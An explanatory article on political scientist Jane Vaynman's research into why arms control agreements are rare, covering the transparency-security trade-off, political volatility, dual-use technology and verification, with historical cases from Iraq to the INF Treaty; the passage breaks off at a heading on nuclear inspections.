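# Jane Vaynman on arms control, dual-use technology and agreements on AI

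## Who is Jane Vaynman, and why does she say arms control is so rare?

Jane Vaynman is a political scientist who studies when rival states agree to limit their weapons and how they check each other's compliance. She is an assistant professor of strategic studies at Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS). She and Andrew Coe developed a general theory of why such agreements are rare. She has extended this work with Tristan Volpe to technologies with both military and civilian uses, including artificial intelligence.

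Jane Vaynman, a native of Kyiv, emigrated to the United States with her family in 1989 and completed a doctorate in government at Harvard in 2014, according to *About Jane Vaynman*, her profile on the website of the PD Soros fellowship programme. She worked at George Washington University and then at Temple University, and from 2022 to 2024 she was a senior adviser in the State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability. Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) listed Johns Hopkins as her current post and Temple as an earlier one in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), its announcement of a talk by her for October 2026. Her old Temple page, which has her on leave for the State Department job, is out of date.

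### What counts as arms control

Vaynman's definition of arms control covers more than the Cold War treaties between Washington and Moscow that the phrase tends to call to mind. She uses the one Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin proposed in 1961, which includes any military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, less destructive if it comes, or less costly to prepare for. Limits on the number of missiles and rules about where troops may be stationed both qualify. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), she counts as arms control both the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the Treaty of Versailles, which the victors of the First World War imposed on Germany.

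Monitoring means collecting information about what another state is doing. Verification means using that information to judge whether the state is keeping the agreement. The judgement need not be certain, and Aerospace Corporation (2024) points out that American policy requires verification to be effective, not foolproof. A state can do some monitoring without anyone's permission, using its own satellites and intelligence services. Treaties call this "national technical means", though "unilateral collection" is a plainer term. On-site inspection, however, requires the monitored state to let foreigners into its factories or bases.

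Vaynman's data contain about 225 formal agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. The count leaves out unwritten restraint, so it understates how often rivals hold back. Even so, it is a small number beside the cost of arming. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put the world's military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion. (The *American Political Science Review* published the article online in December 2019 and in print in 2020.)

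They find this spending puzzling for the same reason that political scientists find war puzzling. Weapons improve a state's prospects in a war, which lets it demand more concessions without fighting one. But the two sides could agree on those concessions directly and save the money, so the question is why they don't.

### The theory, step by step

Coe and Vaynman model two states, one that can arm and one that monitors it and can react. The two are dividing something they both want, such as territory or influence. In each round, the monitoring state either offers a division or takes a costly step, such as an invasion, limited strikes, sanctions, support for a coup or an arms build-up of its own. The arming state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, whether to accept the offer, and whether to invest in weapons. Investing is costly and has a small chance of success. If it succeeds,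 both states learn of it, and the newly armed state can demand a larger share.

Without a deal, the arming state invests in weapons and keeps outsiders out, and the other side tolerates this, fights, or arms in return. The arming state stays closed to protect its chances in a conflict, as Coe and Vaynman explain in their online appendix. It isn't trying to hide the weapons programme, since both sides know in this situation that it exists.

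A deal saves both sides these costs. The arming state abstains, and in return the monitoring state offers it a better division. The arming state will still be tempted to take the better offer and build weapons in secret, so the deal has to make cheating a bad bet. For a deal that relies on unilateral collection alone, which Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, the condition is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

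Here S is the value that the deal saves, λ is the chance that one round of investment succeeds, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an investment. The cost of investing is k, G is what the arming state gains by being armed rather than caught and punished, and δ discounts the future. The left-hand side is the reward at stake multiplied by the chance that cheating is detected, and the right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The inequality holds only if τ is high enough, and they call this minimum level of monitoring the transparency requirement.

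If satellites and spies cannot provide that level of monitoring, the arming state can make up the difference by admitting inspectors, in an open deal. But inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned missiles also learn the layout of the base, the condition of the troops and perhaps the best way to attack it. This knowledge improves the monitoring state's prospects in a war, and that state cannot commit itself not to use it. So there is also a maximum level of monitoring, the security requirement, above which the monitoring state would do better to attack or to build up its own arms than to keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman call the tension between the two requirements the transparency-security trade-off. When the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of inspection is acceptable to both sides, even though both would gain from an agreement.

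Some invented numbers illustrate how narrow the window can be. Suppose the disputed good is worth 100 over all future rounds (with δ at 0.99), and war would destroy 3, leaving the monitoring state with 47 and the arming state with 50. Investing costs 1 a round and has a 5 per cent chance of success, which would raise the arming state's war prospects to 80. The inequality then requires roughly a 12 per cent chance of detection per round. If unilateral collection gives only a 5 per cent chance, the arming state must open up. But if openness raises the monitoring state's war prospects from 47 to above about 49.5, no division of the 100 will keep both sides in the deal.

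Without the trade-off, a deal would always be available in the model, however great the temptation to cheat and however slow the other side's response. With good enough monitoring, the monitoring state would learn of any cheating at once and react just as it would have with no deal, so it would lose nothing by trying. In the model, then, the difficulty arises entirely because inspectors also see things other than what they came to inspect.

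The trade-off is more severe for some weapons and some states than for others. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear weapon, with a ban on turning that material into warheads. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow. Building a warhead takes little space, can pass for conventional explosives testing, and could happen on any of many military bases, so inspectors would need to visit places full of other secrets. A closed society has more to lose from an inspection than one whose newspapers already print much of what an inspector would find. In the version of Coe and Vaynman's model where both states can arm and monitor each other, a trade-off that is too severe for either state is enough to prevent a deal.

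### Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War

Coe and Vaynman trace the mechanism most closely in the case of Iraq. Before its defeat in 1991, Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and had come very close to a nuclear one. By 1996 it had suspended these programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States nevertheless kept up sanctions and strikes, and invaded in 2003. Both governments would have been better off with a deal in which Iraq disarmed, proved it, and avoided sanctions and attack.

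Unilateral intelligence collection could not provide the proof. American intelligence had missed the extent of the nuclear programme before 1991, and Iraq kept hiding most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. By 2002, the American finding that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons rested almost entirely on presumption. Because Iraq was good at concealment, a lack of evidence did not reassure anyone.

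That left inspections, for which Coe and Vaynman draw on a study by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz. Inspectors needed to enter the presidential palaces, where Saddam lived, because they were big enough to conceal weapons work. They also needed the files and staff of the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. Washington was meanwhile trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime, and almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites linked to the regime's security. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

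The recordings and the pattern of obstruction are good evidence, because the recordings show that the regime expressed this fear in private, and the obstruction occurred where the theory predicts. Coe and Vaynman also claim that if inspections had not endangered the regime, Iraq could have accepted them however extensive they were, and there would have been no war. This is harder to accept, because a government that meant to restart its programmes had another reason to dislike permanent inspectors, and Iraq may have doubted that Washington would lift the sanctions even if it disclosed everything. Their evidence that thorough inspection was feasible comes partly from the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion had removed the regime.

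### Warships, aircraft and missiles

Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought inspection of their numbers "clearly unnecessary", so the Washington and London naval treaties were closed deals. Aircraft were harder to limit because factories and planes could switch from civilian to military use. Inspections could have dealt with that, as Allied supervision of Germany after 1919 had shown, but Britain refused them. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and ministers worried about exposing what one of them called the "bareness of the cupboard". The danger in disclosure can come from a state's allies as well as its enemies, and the ministers were partly afraid that France, an ally, might stop believing in Britain's promise to defend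 it.

Coe and Vaynman compare Cold War attempts at similar agreements. In 1964 the United States unsuccessfully proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, with inspections that American officials privately did not want on their own soil either. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, which had no inspections, because satellites could by then count missile launchers. This suggests that satellites helped make agreement possible, but they were not the only thing that had changed. Coe and Vaynman note that the 1964 freeze would have locked the Soviet Union into an inferior position.

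Their example of an open deal is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF). These missiles moved on launchers at night, out of sight of satellites. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in American plants. American engineers found a narrower method, which was to place a type of X-ray sensor at the gate of one Soviet factory. It would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of a permitted missile that looked much like it. Soviet leaders came to think that their generals were hiding disorder more than military secrets.

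The sensor fits the theory well because it changed what an inspection would reveal. The Soviet change of mind is more ambiguous evidence. Coe and Vaynman measure the severity of the trade-off largely by what policymakers said about it, and leaders who already want a treaty may find its risks easier to accept.

The rivalries in the three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending.

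### Rival explanations

Perhaps some states see no benefit in restraint. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2025) argues that China and Russia want to overturn the stability that American negotiators are trying to protect, and that meaningful arms control with them is therefore impossible. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, makes the milder point that the question of whether adversaries want to negotiate comes before the question of how to enforce a deal.

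Coe and Vaynman reply that hostility does not remove the gain from arms control. The two states in their model want opposite things, and a state bent on superiority should still prefer to get it cheaply. Maurer (2018) provides historical support in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finding that governments have used negotiations to seek advantage as well as disarmament and stability. But the reply depends on the model's assumption that both sides know everything except whether the other is secretly investing, so they cannot disagree about who would win an arms race. Real rivals can disagree, and if each expects to win, there may be no division that satisfies both. Vaynman does not try to settle this in her book, which takes the gains from cooperation as its premise. Her theory explains why states that could benefit from a deal fail to reach one, but it does not show that any particular pair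 of rivals could benefit.

Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating, the more familiar explanation, is real but explains little by itself. A state can always dispel that fear by granting enough access, so the question is why states refuse to grant it. The record of past violations supports their argument. Egel and Vaynman (2021) note in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that Washington signed the INF treaty even though the Soviet Union had broken both the SALT II agreement and the 1972 treaty on missile defences, and that Moscow addressed those violations only two years later.

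Domestic politics is a stronger rival explanation. Coe and Vaynman argue that hawks can block treaties only because the trade-off keeps monitoring below the level that would satisfy them. This assumes that some level of monitoring would satisfy them. In 1963 Moscow offered three inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026), who applies the trade-off to AI, treats both figures in *Proving the Negative* as political judgements about how much doubt was tolerable, and adds that opponents of a ban could always describe another way to evade it. Safer inspections would not help against an opponent who raises the standard each time negotiators meet it.

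The theory also leads one to expect some deals that do not exist. Coe and Vaynman predict a closed deal wherever unilateral collection is good enough relative to the temptation to cheat, and they give large warships as an example of a weapon that is easy to watch. Satellites now track warships better than spies did in 1922, yet no treaty limits the size of the American and Chinese fleets. Perhaps the temptation to cheat is greater now, or one side expects to gain from the race. Either way, an observer can't predict when rivals will agree to limit a weapon just from knowing that it is easy to watch. In her 2026 book, Vaynman looks to domestic political upheaval to explain the timing.

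## What can make an agreement between enemies possible?

Coe and Vaynman argue that a deal fails when the inspections needed to prove compliance would also expose too much of the inspected state's defences. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) explains why better monitoring technology often doesn't solve this problem. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues instead that political change inside the rival states can make an agreement possible.

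### Better monitoring tools

A better monitoring tool can make agreement harder. Suppose the two invented rivals are again dividing a good worth 100, war would leave the monitoring state with 47 and the arming state with 50, and the costs and odds of arming are the same as before.

Suppose one inspection tool has a 90 per cent chance of detecting cheating in each round, but reveals so much that the monitoring state's war prospects rise from 47 to 50. The arming state could then get at most 50 from a deal, no more than it would get by fighting. It would have nothing to lose by cheating, so no deal would hold. A cruder tool has only a 30 per cent chance of detecting cheating, but raises the monitoring state's prospects only to 48. A deal then requires a detection chance of about 21 per cent, so the cruder tool is good enough.

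Vaynman therefore considers how much a technology detects, but also how it affects unilateral collection and concealment, and whether it lets states demonstrate control over information. Unilateral collection matters because a treaty exposes nothing new if a rival can already see the same things from orbit. Concealment matters because weapons that are easier to hide require more intrusive inspections, which expose more.

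A state has demonstrable control if it can confirm for itself what a monitoring tool does and does not collect. The inspectors' promises are not enough, because the state fears their government. The X-ray sensor at the Soviet missile factory offered this kind of control, and so did the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The observed country could examine the aircraft and its cameras beforehand, put its own people on board and obtain the images. Egel and Vaynman add that a government can share information collected under a treaty without revealing its intelligence sources. The United States shared Open Skies images in this way during the 2014 crisis in Ukraine.

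Vaynman applies these criteria to small satellites, drones, AI and additive manufacturing (3-D printing). They don't support a general conclusion about technology. Small satellites are cheap enough to launch in large numbers, so they can photograph the same site often without anyone's permission. That helps a state count its rival's mobile missile launchers, but also find and destroy them. The rival has no control over the pictures and may respond by hiding more. A drone flown under an agreement is easier for the host country to accept, because it can check the drone's camera and set its route.

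AI is considered here as a tool for analyzing images and other data, not as the thing an agreement would limit. It lets analysts search far more material for signs of a violation. But it weakens demonstrable control, because a state can check what a camera records but not what a rival's software will infer from the recording, perhaps years later and in combination with other data. Additive manufacturing mainly makes concealment easier. If a state could print missile parts in ordinary workshops, there would be fewer distinctive factories for satellites to detect, and inspectors would need access to more places.

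Montgomery similarly argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that 3-D printing, AI and remote sensing do not by themselves help or hinder the spread of nuclear weapons.

Some recent proposals try to give the monitored state more control. In *Inspections without Inspectors*, Morić and Korda (2025) propose verifying nuclear limits by "cooperative technical means" instead of on-site inspection. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, already had a similar measure. On request, a state had to display certain mobile launchers or bombers in the open, where the other side's satellites could count them. The monitored state knows exactly what it is exposing, but the method is of little use for warheads stored under a roof.

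UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, goes further with "demonstrative verification", in which a state uses open data and widely available monitoring tools to prove its own restraint without any treaty. Because the state has almost complete control over what it reveals, a rival who suspects cheating at another site has little reason to be reassured.

Technology also seems to change too slowly to explain when deals happen. In November 1983 the Soviet Union walked out of the INF talks, and four years later it agreed to admit American inspectors to its missile sites. Satellites and sensors had not improved enough in that time to explain the change.

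### Hedging and risking

Vaynman defines political volatility as a significant change in a state's political conditions that makes a shift in its foreign policy possible. A new leader or a wave of protests can have this effect. Other governments then become less sure that the state will behave as it did before.

In Vaynman's argument, uncertainty is about whether a rival has a strong or a weak incentive to cheat. A government has a firm belief if it puts the chance of a strong incentive at 90 per cent or 10 per cent, and is most uncertain at 50 per cent. Uncertainty increases as the estimate moves towards 50 per cent from either direction, so a government that becomes less certain about its enemy may still think the enemy will probably cheat. News that settles the matter, such as a new leader openly breaking with the old policy, does not count as an increase in uncertainty.

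This produces two paths to an agreement. Where states already expect each other to show restraint, they can rely on an informal understanding and save the cost of monitoring. If one of them becomes less predictable, the other hedges by asking for a formal agreement with light monitoring, such as regular reports. Where states expect each other to cheat, they sign nothing. If one of them becomes less predictable, a deal may be worth trying, which Vaynman calls risking, but only with monitoring intensive enough to limit the damage if that state does cheat.

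The figures below are illustrative, not Vaynman's. A deal that the rival keeps has a payoff of 10, and no deal has a payoff of 0. Being cheated has a payoff of −10 with no monitoring, −6 with light monitoring and −2 with intensive monitoring, because earlier detection leaves more time to respond. Light monitoring itself subtracts 0.5 and intensive monitoring 2.5, including the harm from the secrets it gives away. If the chance of facing a cheat is 0.3, a deal with light monitoring has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 6 − 0.5 = 4.7.

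| Chance of facing a cheat | Informal restraint | Light monitoring | Intensive monitoring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 6.3 | Informal restraint |
| 0.3 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 3.9 | Light monitoring |
| 0.6 | −2.0 | −0.1 | 0.3 | Intensive monitoring |
| 0.9 | −8.0 | −4.9 | −3.3 | No deal |

Hedging here means responding to a rise in the estimated chance of facing a cheat from 0.1 to 0.3, and risking means responding to a fall from 0.9 to 0.6. With these numbers, there is little room for risking, because intensive monitoring is the best choice only when that chance is between 0.5 and about 0.63. A new leader who lowers the estimate from 0.9 to 0.7 therefore doesn't change the best choice.

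Technology and politics can also make a deal possible together. Suppose a sensor with demonstrable control cuts the cost of intensive monitoring from 2.5 to 1.5. At 0.9, no deal is worth having even with the sensor, but at 0.7, a deal is now worth 0.1. In this example, neither the sensor nor the new leader would have been enough alone.

The table covers only one government's choice, but an agreement depends on the choices of two governments. In Vaynman's own model, the states bargain over how much monitoring to accept.

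### The statistical evidence

Vaynman first tested the argument in her 2014 dissertation, using data on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. She looked at whether pairs of states signed an agreement and how much monitoring it contained. She measured "top down" volatility by changes of chief executive or cabinet, and "bottom up" volatility by demonstrations, riots or strikes.

Vaynman first uses logit models, which estimate the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, to test whether volatility makes states more likely to sign an agreement. She then tests whether volatility leads to light or intensive monitoring, using a generalised ordered logit, which ranks the outcomes by level of monitoring but allows volatility to have a different effect at each step up the ranking. She also runs a version that does not rank the outcomes. She needs this flexibility because having no treaty can mean either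 that two states trust each other or that they have given up on cooperation. To tell these situations apart, she estimates states' policy positions from their votes in the United Nations.

After controlling for other influences, Vaynman found that both kinds of volatility made an agreement more likely. As she had expected, their effect on the type of monitoring depended on the two states' earlier relationship.

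The second finding is more telling. A government facing strikes or riots may want to cut military spending, which could produce more agreements without any change in what its rival believes. But a need to save money would not obviously lead friendly pairs of governments to choose light monitoring and hostile pairs to choose intensive monitoring. Votes in the United Nations are only a rough guide to these relationships, because they reflect general diplomatic alignment. A government can vote with another and still suspect it of building weapons in secret.

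Volatility may make an agreement more likely, but the effect must also be small in absolute terms, because most episodes of volatility are not followed by an agreement. The agreements in Vaynman's data average fewer than one a year, while a government falls or large protests break out somewhere in the world almost every month.

### The INF negotiations

The INF Treaty is Vaynman's main example of risking. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Talks began in 1981, when the United States offered to cancel its planned deployments in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own missiles of this kind. In 1982 the two chief negotiators worked out a compromise during a walk in the woods near Geneva, but both governments rejected it. The Soviet delegation left the talks in late 1983, when the first American missiles arrived in Europe.

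Leonid Brezhnev died in November 1982. His successors, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, each died after little more than a year in office, and Mikhail Gorbachev took over in March 1985. Within months Gorbachev replaced Andrei Gromyko, foreign minister since 1957, and in 1987 he replaced the defence minister after a West German teenager landed a small plane beside Red Square.

American officials were still unsure whether they could trust the Soviet Union. On September 10, 1987, President Reagan's advisers met in his Miami hotel room to settle the American position on the remaining issues. Verification was at the top of their list, and Vaynman recounts that they argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really intended to limit their arms. The two governments signed the INF Treaty three months later. She writes that the doubts on both sides "likely enabled it".

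The level of inspection supports Vaynman's reading. Washington could have settled for less inspection if it had simply decided that Gorbachev was sincere. She considers two rival explanations, but neither explains why the Americans cared so much about inspections so late in the talks. One is that the new American missiles forced Moscow to give way, and the other is that Gorbachev's "new thinking" had changed what the Soviet Union wanted.

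But American doubt cannot explain why Moscow let the inspectors in. Earlier Soviet leaders had feared that openness to Western audiences would make their citizens question the system's authority. Egel and Vaynman write that the leadership's view of how much secrecy it needed changed in the mid-1980s. In the terms of the table, intensive monitoring became less harmful to Moscow at about the same time as the expected chance of cheating fell, and the case can't show how much each change contributed.

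There is also less evidence of uncertainty on the Soviet side. In late 1986 Gorbachev's advisers noted that Reagan was in a "serious position" at home after the Iran–Contra scandal and Republican losses in Congress. Vaynman infers that Soviet leaders "must have wondered" whether American policy was about to change, but acknowledges that precise accounts are scarce.

The successions before Gorbachev are hard for the theory to explain. Two new leaders in under two years should have raised uncertainty, but no treaty followed. Vaynman treats Gorbachev's arrival as different from theirs, which is fair, given how much else he changed. But this means an observer has to judge which new leaders the theory applies to, which is much easier in hindsight.

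### Volatility that destroys agreements

Vaynman's shorter case studies also include some failures. Tensions between India and Pakistan had eased somewhat in the 1990s, and both countries had new governments when they signed the Lahore Declaration in February 1999. The declaration, which Vaynman classes as a hedge, led to advance notice of missile tests. Within months the two countries were fighting at Kargil in Kashmir. In Iran, mass protests followed the disputed presidential election of 2009, and a proposal to exchange Iranian uranium for reactor fuel collapsed. Hassan Rouhani's election in 2013 made possible the nuclear deal of 2015, which included extensive inspections. American politics changed, and President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018.

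Biffi and Winkler, who study economic agreements, describe how domestic turmoil can hinder a deal. A negotiator needs terms that the other side will accept and that people at home will support. When opinion at home is unstable, the negotiator can't tell which terms people there will support now or later. Biffi and Winkler think this has contributed to the decline in new economic agreements over the past decade.

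Biffi and Winkler's argument concerns a negotiator's own country, while Vaynman's concerns the country on the other side, so both can be right. Vaynman's results suggest that, on balance, volatility makes countries more likely to sign an agreement. But a signed agreement can still fail at ratification. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in 1996, and the Senate rejected it three years later, which is the kind of failure one would expect from Biffi and Winkler's argument.

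Part of Vaynman's answer is that both paths in the theory begin with no formal agreement, so political change has no treaty to destroy. This is consistent, but it leaves open whether an agreement made possible by one upheaval will survive the next.

Egel and Vaynman argue, more practically, that negotiators can design agreements to withstand trouble. American and Soviet negotiators set up a joint commission in 1972 to handle compliance disputes, and the Iran deal allowed sanctions to "snap back" if Iran broke its terms, without any party having to withdraw. The snapback clause was a safeguard against Iranian cheating, but it did nothing to keep the United States in the deal. Egel and Vaynman add that waiting for good relations means missing chances, since states have signed agreements in bad times as well as good.

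### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on February 5, 2026, the month Vaynman's book came out. In Harvard Magazine's *Five Questions with Matthew Bunn*, the nuclear policy scholar noted that the two countries would have no agreed limits for the first time in half a century. The Center for Strategic and International Studies presented Vaynman's talk there in April as a source of lessons for this situation and for American efforts to open arms control talks with China. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, drew an optimistic lesson in her endorsement of the book, advising all three governments to look for openings in times of rapid change and mistrust.

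The theory is less encouraging about the near future. Washington expects Moscow and Beijing to seek an advantage, so any deal would have to come through risking, with intensive monitoring. American officials would need a reason to doubt their pessimism before they tried that. When New START expired, Vladimir Putin had dominated Russian politics for a quarter of a century and Xi Jinping had led China for 13 years. The United States was the volatile country, because its arms control policy had swung with each recent change of president. That may make Russian and Chinese leaders less sure what to expect from Washington, but it gives Washington no new reason to take a chance on them.

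Russia had offered to stay within New START's limits for a time without a new treaty. Bunn thought this "not a great offer" but worth accepting. By Vaynman's logic, informal restraint suits states that already expect each other to comply, and Russia and the United States do not. It could still work for missile silos and submarines in port, which satellites can count, but satellites are much less help in counting the warheads on each missile, which New START had used on-site inspections to check.

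## How does dual-use technology limit what can be verified?

The United States and the Soviet Union signed several treaties limiting long-range missiles, but their talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe argue that such differences depend on how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Being dual-use cannot by itself explain why an agreement fails, because almost every weapon has a related civilian technology and every modern arms control agreement has limited something with civilian uses.

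The journal *International Organization* gave the article its 2023 Robert O. Keohane Award for the best research article by an untenured scholar, according to *Dual Use Deception* (2025), a podcast with Vaynman, Volpe and Rick Landgraf.

### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe use four attributes to judge how easily the military and civilian versions of a technology can be distinguished. Physical characteristics such as heavy guns and armour identify a warship, but the microbes in a weapon may be the same as those in a medical laboratory. Development pathways diverge when the two versions need different equipment and manufacturing methods. Deployment patterns differ when armed forces base or operate the technology in ways that civilians do not. Conversion speed is how fast a state could turn the civilian version into a weapon, and a slow conversion gives other states time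 to notice.

If a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, a state can break an agreement by passing off military work as civilian. Other states then need better intelligence or closer inspections to detect violations, and this need is the detection constraint. The online appendix to *Dual Use Deception* (2023) gives the example of Germany after the First World War, where many of the country's 7,000 factories could produce both military and civilian goods. Allied inspectors had to separate general-purpose machines from those meant for making arms. The firm Rheinmetall made artillery while claiming to develop railway equipment. Inspectors had to return repeatedly without warning, and Germany could not refuse because it had lost the war.

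Vaynman and Volpe assess a technology's integration by its range of uses and its marginal cost, because a technology that is cheap to make and use tends to spread. They adapt these two attributes from economists' work on general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine. They score military and civilian integration separately. Armies use artillery for many purposes, for example, but its main civilian use is setting off avalanches safely.

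High integration produces the disclosure constraint because it increases what else an inspection can reveal. Suppose two rivals agree to limit armed drones. An inspector in a drone factory might find a weakness that the country's unarmed reconnaissance drones share. At an air base, the inspector would see whatever else was parked there. Even a visit to a civilian factory could help a rival estimate how many drones the country could build in a war and decide which plants to bomb. It could also reveal the design of a valuable commercial power system.

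In Coe and Vaynman's model, low distinguishability raises the minimum level of monitoring a deal needs, and high integration lowers the maximum level at which a deal is still possible.

### The four zones

Combining the two dimensions gives four zones, each with its own expected kind of agreement.

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | Permissive zone: few obstacles to a deal | Detection constraint: intrusive inspection of a narrow range of activities |
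| **High integration** | Disclosure constraint: unilateral collection or tightly restricted inspections | Dead zone: almost no acceptable deal |

Invented figures, not Vaynman and Volpe's, can illustrate why the dead zone is so much worse than the other three cases. Suppose a limit on some weapon brings each side a benefit of 10. Verifying it takes 1 unit of access if military and civilian uses are easy to distinguish, and 4 units if they are not. Each unit of access reduces that benefit by 1 for a niche technology and by 3 for an integrated one. The total loss is then 1 in the permissive zone, 3 under the disclosure constraint, 4 under the detection constraint and 12 in the dead zone, which is the only case where the loss exceeds the benefit.

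The result depends on how much the limit is worth to the states. If it were worth 15, they would accept even the dead zone's burdens, and if it were worth 3.5, they would reject the limit under the detection constraint too. Vaynman and Volpe therefore make their predictions with all else held equal. States can also reduce the burden by banning less. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which other states could observe, but did not stop countries from producing and stockpiling them.

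A technology can change zones, as drones did. Until the mid-2000s, hardly anyone outside the armed forces and intelligence services flew advanced drones. Vaynman and Volpe date the change to 2006, when the US aviation regulator issued its first commercial drone licence. Drones had few civilian uses before then, and military ones were easy to distinguish from civilian ones. Soon they were common in both military and civilian use and hard to tell apart, which put them in the dead zone.

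### Building the data set

No standard list of military technologies existed, so Vaynman and Volpe made their own. They included every technology that states have used operationally as a weapon or a weapon platform since the industrial revolution, and left out components, supporting technologies and methods of production. To check that they had missed nothing important, they read the full text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. The final list had 24 technologies, five of which changed enough to count as two episodes each, making 29 episodes in total.

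For each episode they wrote a case study, scored the technology on both dimensions, and looked at what states had agreed or tried to agree, what monitoring the agreements contained, and what officials said about that monitoring. An agreement on an integrated technology supports the theory if it avoids inspections or restricts them tightly. For example, the 1953 Korean armistice confined inspectors to designated ports of entry, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited when and where inspectors could go.

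Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 episodes strongly support their theory, one moderately supports it and five are neutral. In three of the neutral episodes, on airships, railway guns and torpedoes, victorious powers imposed the limits. In the other two, on early firearms and hypersonic vehicles, states had other reasons not to want arms control.

### Missiles and space rockets

Coe and Vaynman attribute the success of SALT I largely to satellites that could count missile launchers. Vaynman and Volpe add that the missiles themselves had become easier to recognise.

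In the early 1960s the same rockets carried both warheads and spacecraft. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik on a modified R-7 missile, and the United States put its early Mercury capsules into orbit on modified Atlas missiles. American intelligence reported in 1962 that it had identified the main Soviet space facilities, but that the space and missile programmes shared rockets and launch sites. A country could therefore have evaded a freeze on missiles by stockpiling "space" rockets. To prevent this, the United States proposed that both countries declare their rocket factories, explain the intended use of each space booster, announce every launch and let observers examine the vehicle beforehand, but the Soviet Union refused.

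By the early 1970s, space rockets and missiles had diverged. Space rockets had grown larger, still burned liquid fuel, and took off from well-known sites after days of preparation. Missiles had moved into hardened silos, and some would later move onto mobile launchers that had no use in civilian spaceflight. American intelligence reported in a 1971 estimate that it could easily tell the two apart. Vaynman and Volpe emphasise that the analysts cited differences in the rockets and launch facilities, not improvements in satellites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and it signed SALT I with the Soviet Union in 1972.

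The estimate is good evidence that civilian rockets had stopped causing confusion. It is weaker evidence that this change made the treaty possible, because satellites were also improving then, and the differences between launch sites helped only if observers could see them.

In 1964, American officials were privately reluctant to admit inspectors, partly because they feared exposing their warheads and the devices that helped warheads get past missile defences. Disclosure was a problem even though Vaynman and Volpe give long-range rockets a low score for integration. Their measure captures how many other things an inspector might learn about, but a niche technology can also hold a few extremely valuable secrets.

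### The anti-satellite talks

Space technology moved in the opposite direction, from the permissive zone to the dead zone. Early satellites could do little, and analysts could often tell what they were for from their orbits and radio signals. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without any inspections, because American officials thought they could detect a deployment large enough to matter. They also saw little reason for the Soviet Union to cheat, since ground-based missiles delivered warheads more cheaply.

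During the 1970s, more spacecraft became able to manoeuvre close to one another and dock. A spacecraft that can reach a satellite to repair it can also destroy it. At the same time, armed forces came to depend on satellites for navigation, communications and targeting, and companies found more commercial uses for them.

In 1978 the Carter administration set out to negotiate a verifiable ban on anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, which had not yet flown in space. The Americans considered it a civilian vehicle and refused, but struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. They also worried that Soviet satellites might conceal weapons.

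The Reagan administration raised both the detection constraint and the disclosure constraint in a 1984 report to Congress. It said a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. It added that giving Soviet inspectors access to American space systems could create an "unacceptable risk" to sensitive information and might harm civilian uses of space.

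The United States and the Soviet Union did sign other arms control agreements: SALT II in 1979, the INF Treaty in 1987 and START I in 1991, the last two with elaborate inspections. This comparison is the best evidence in the article, because poor relations between the two countries should have damaged all the talks, not just those on space.

But the two governments may also have wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons less than they wanted limits on missiles. As armies relied more on satellites, the enemy's satellites became more attractive targets. Vaynman and Volpe note the growing interest in attacking satellites in their appendix, along with a successful American anti-satellite test in 1985. Greater integration therefore made inspections more dangerous and the weapons more useful, and it is hard to tell which effect prevented a ban.

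The Reagan report was also a public argument by a government that was developing such a weapon and had a motive to call a ban unverifiable. The records from the Carter years are more convincing, because officials who were drafting a policy in favour of a ban acknowledged in private that verification would be extremely difficult. Vaynman and Volpe refer readers to the historian Aaron Bateman for an account of the later talks that differs from theirs.

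### Nuclear inspections

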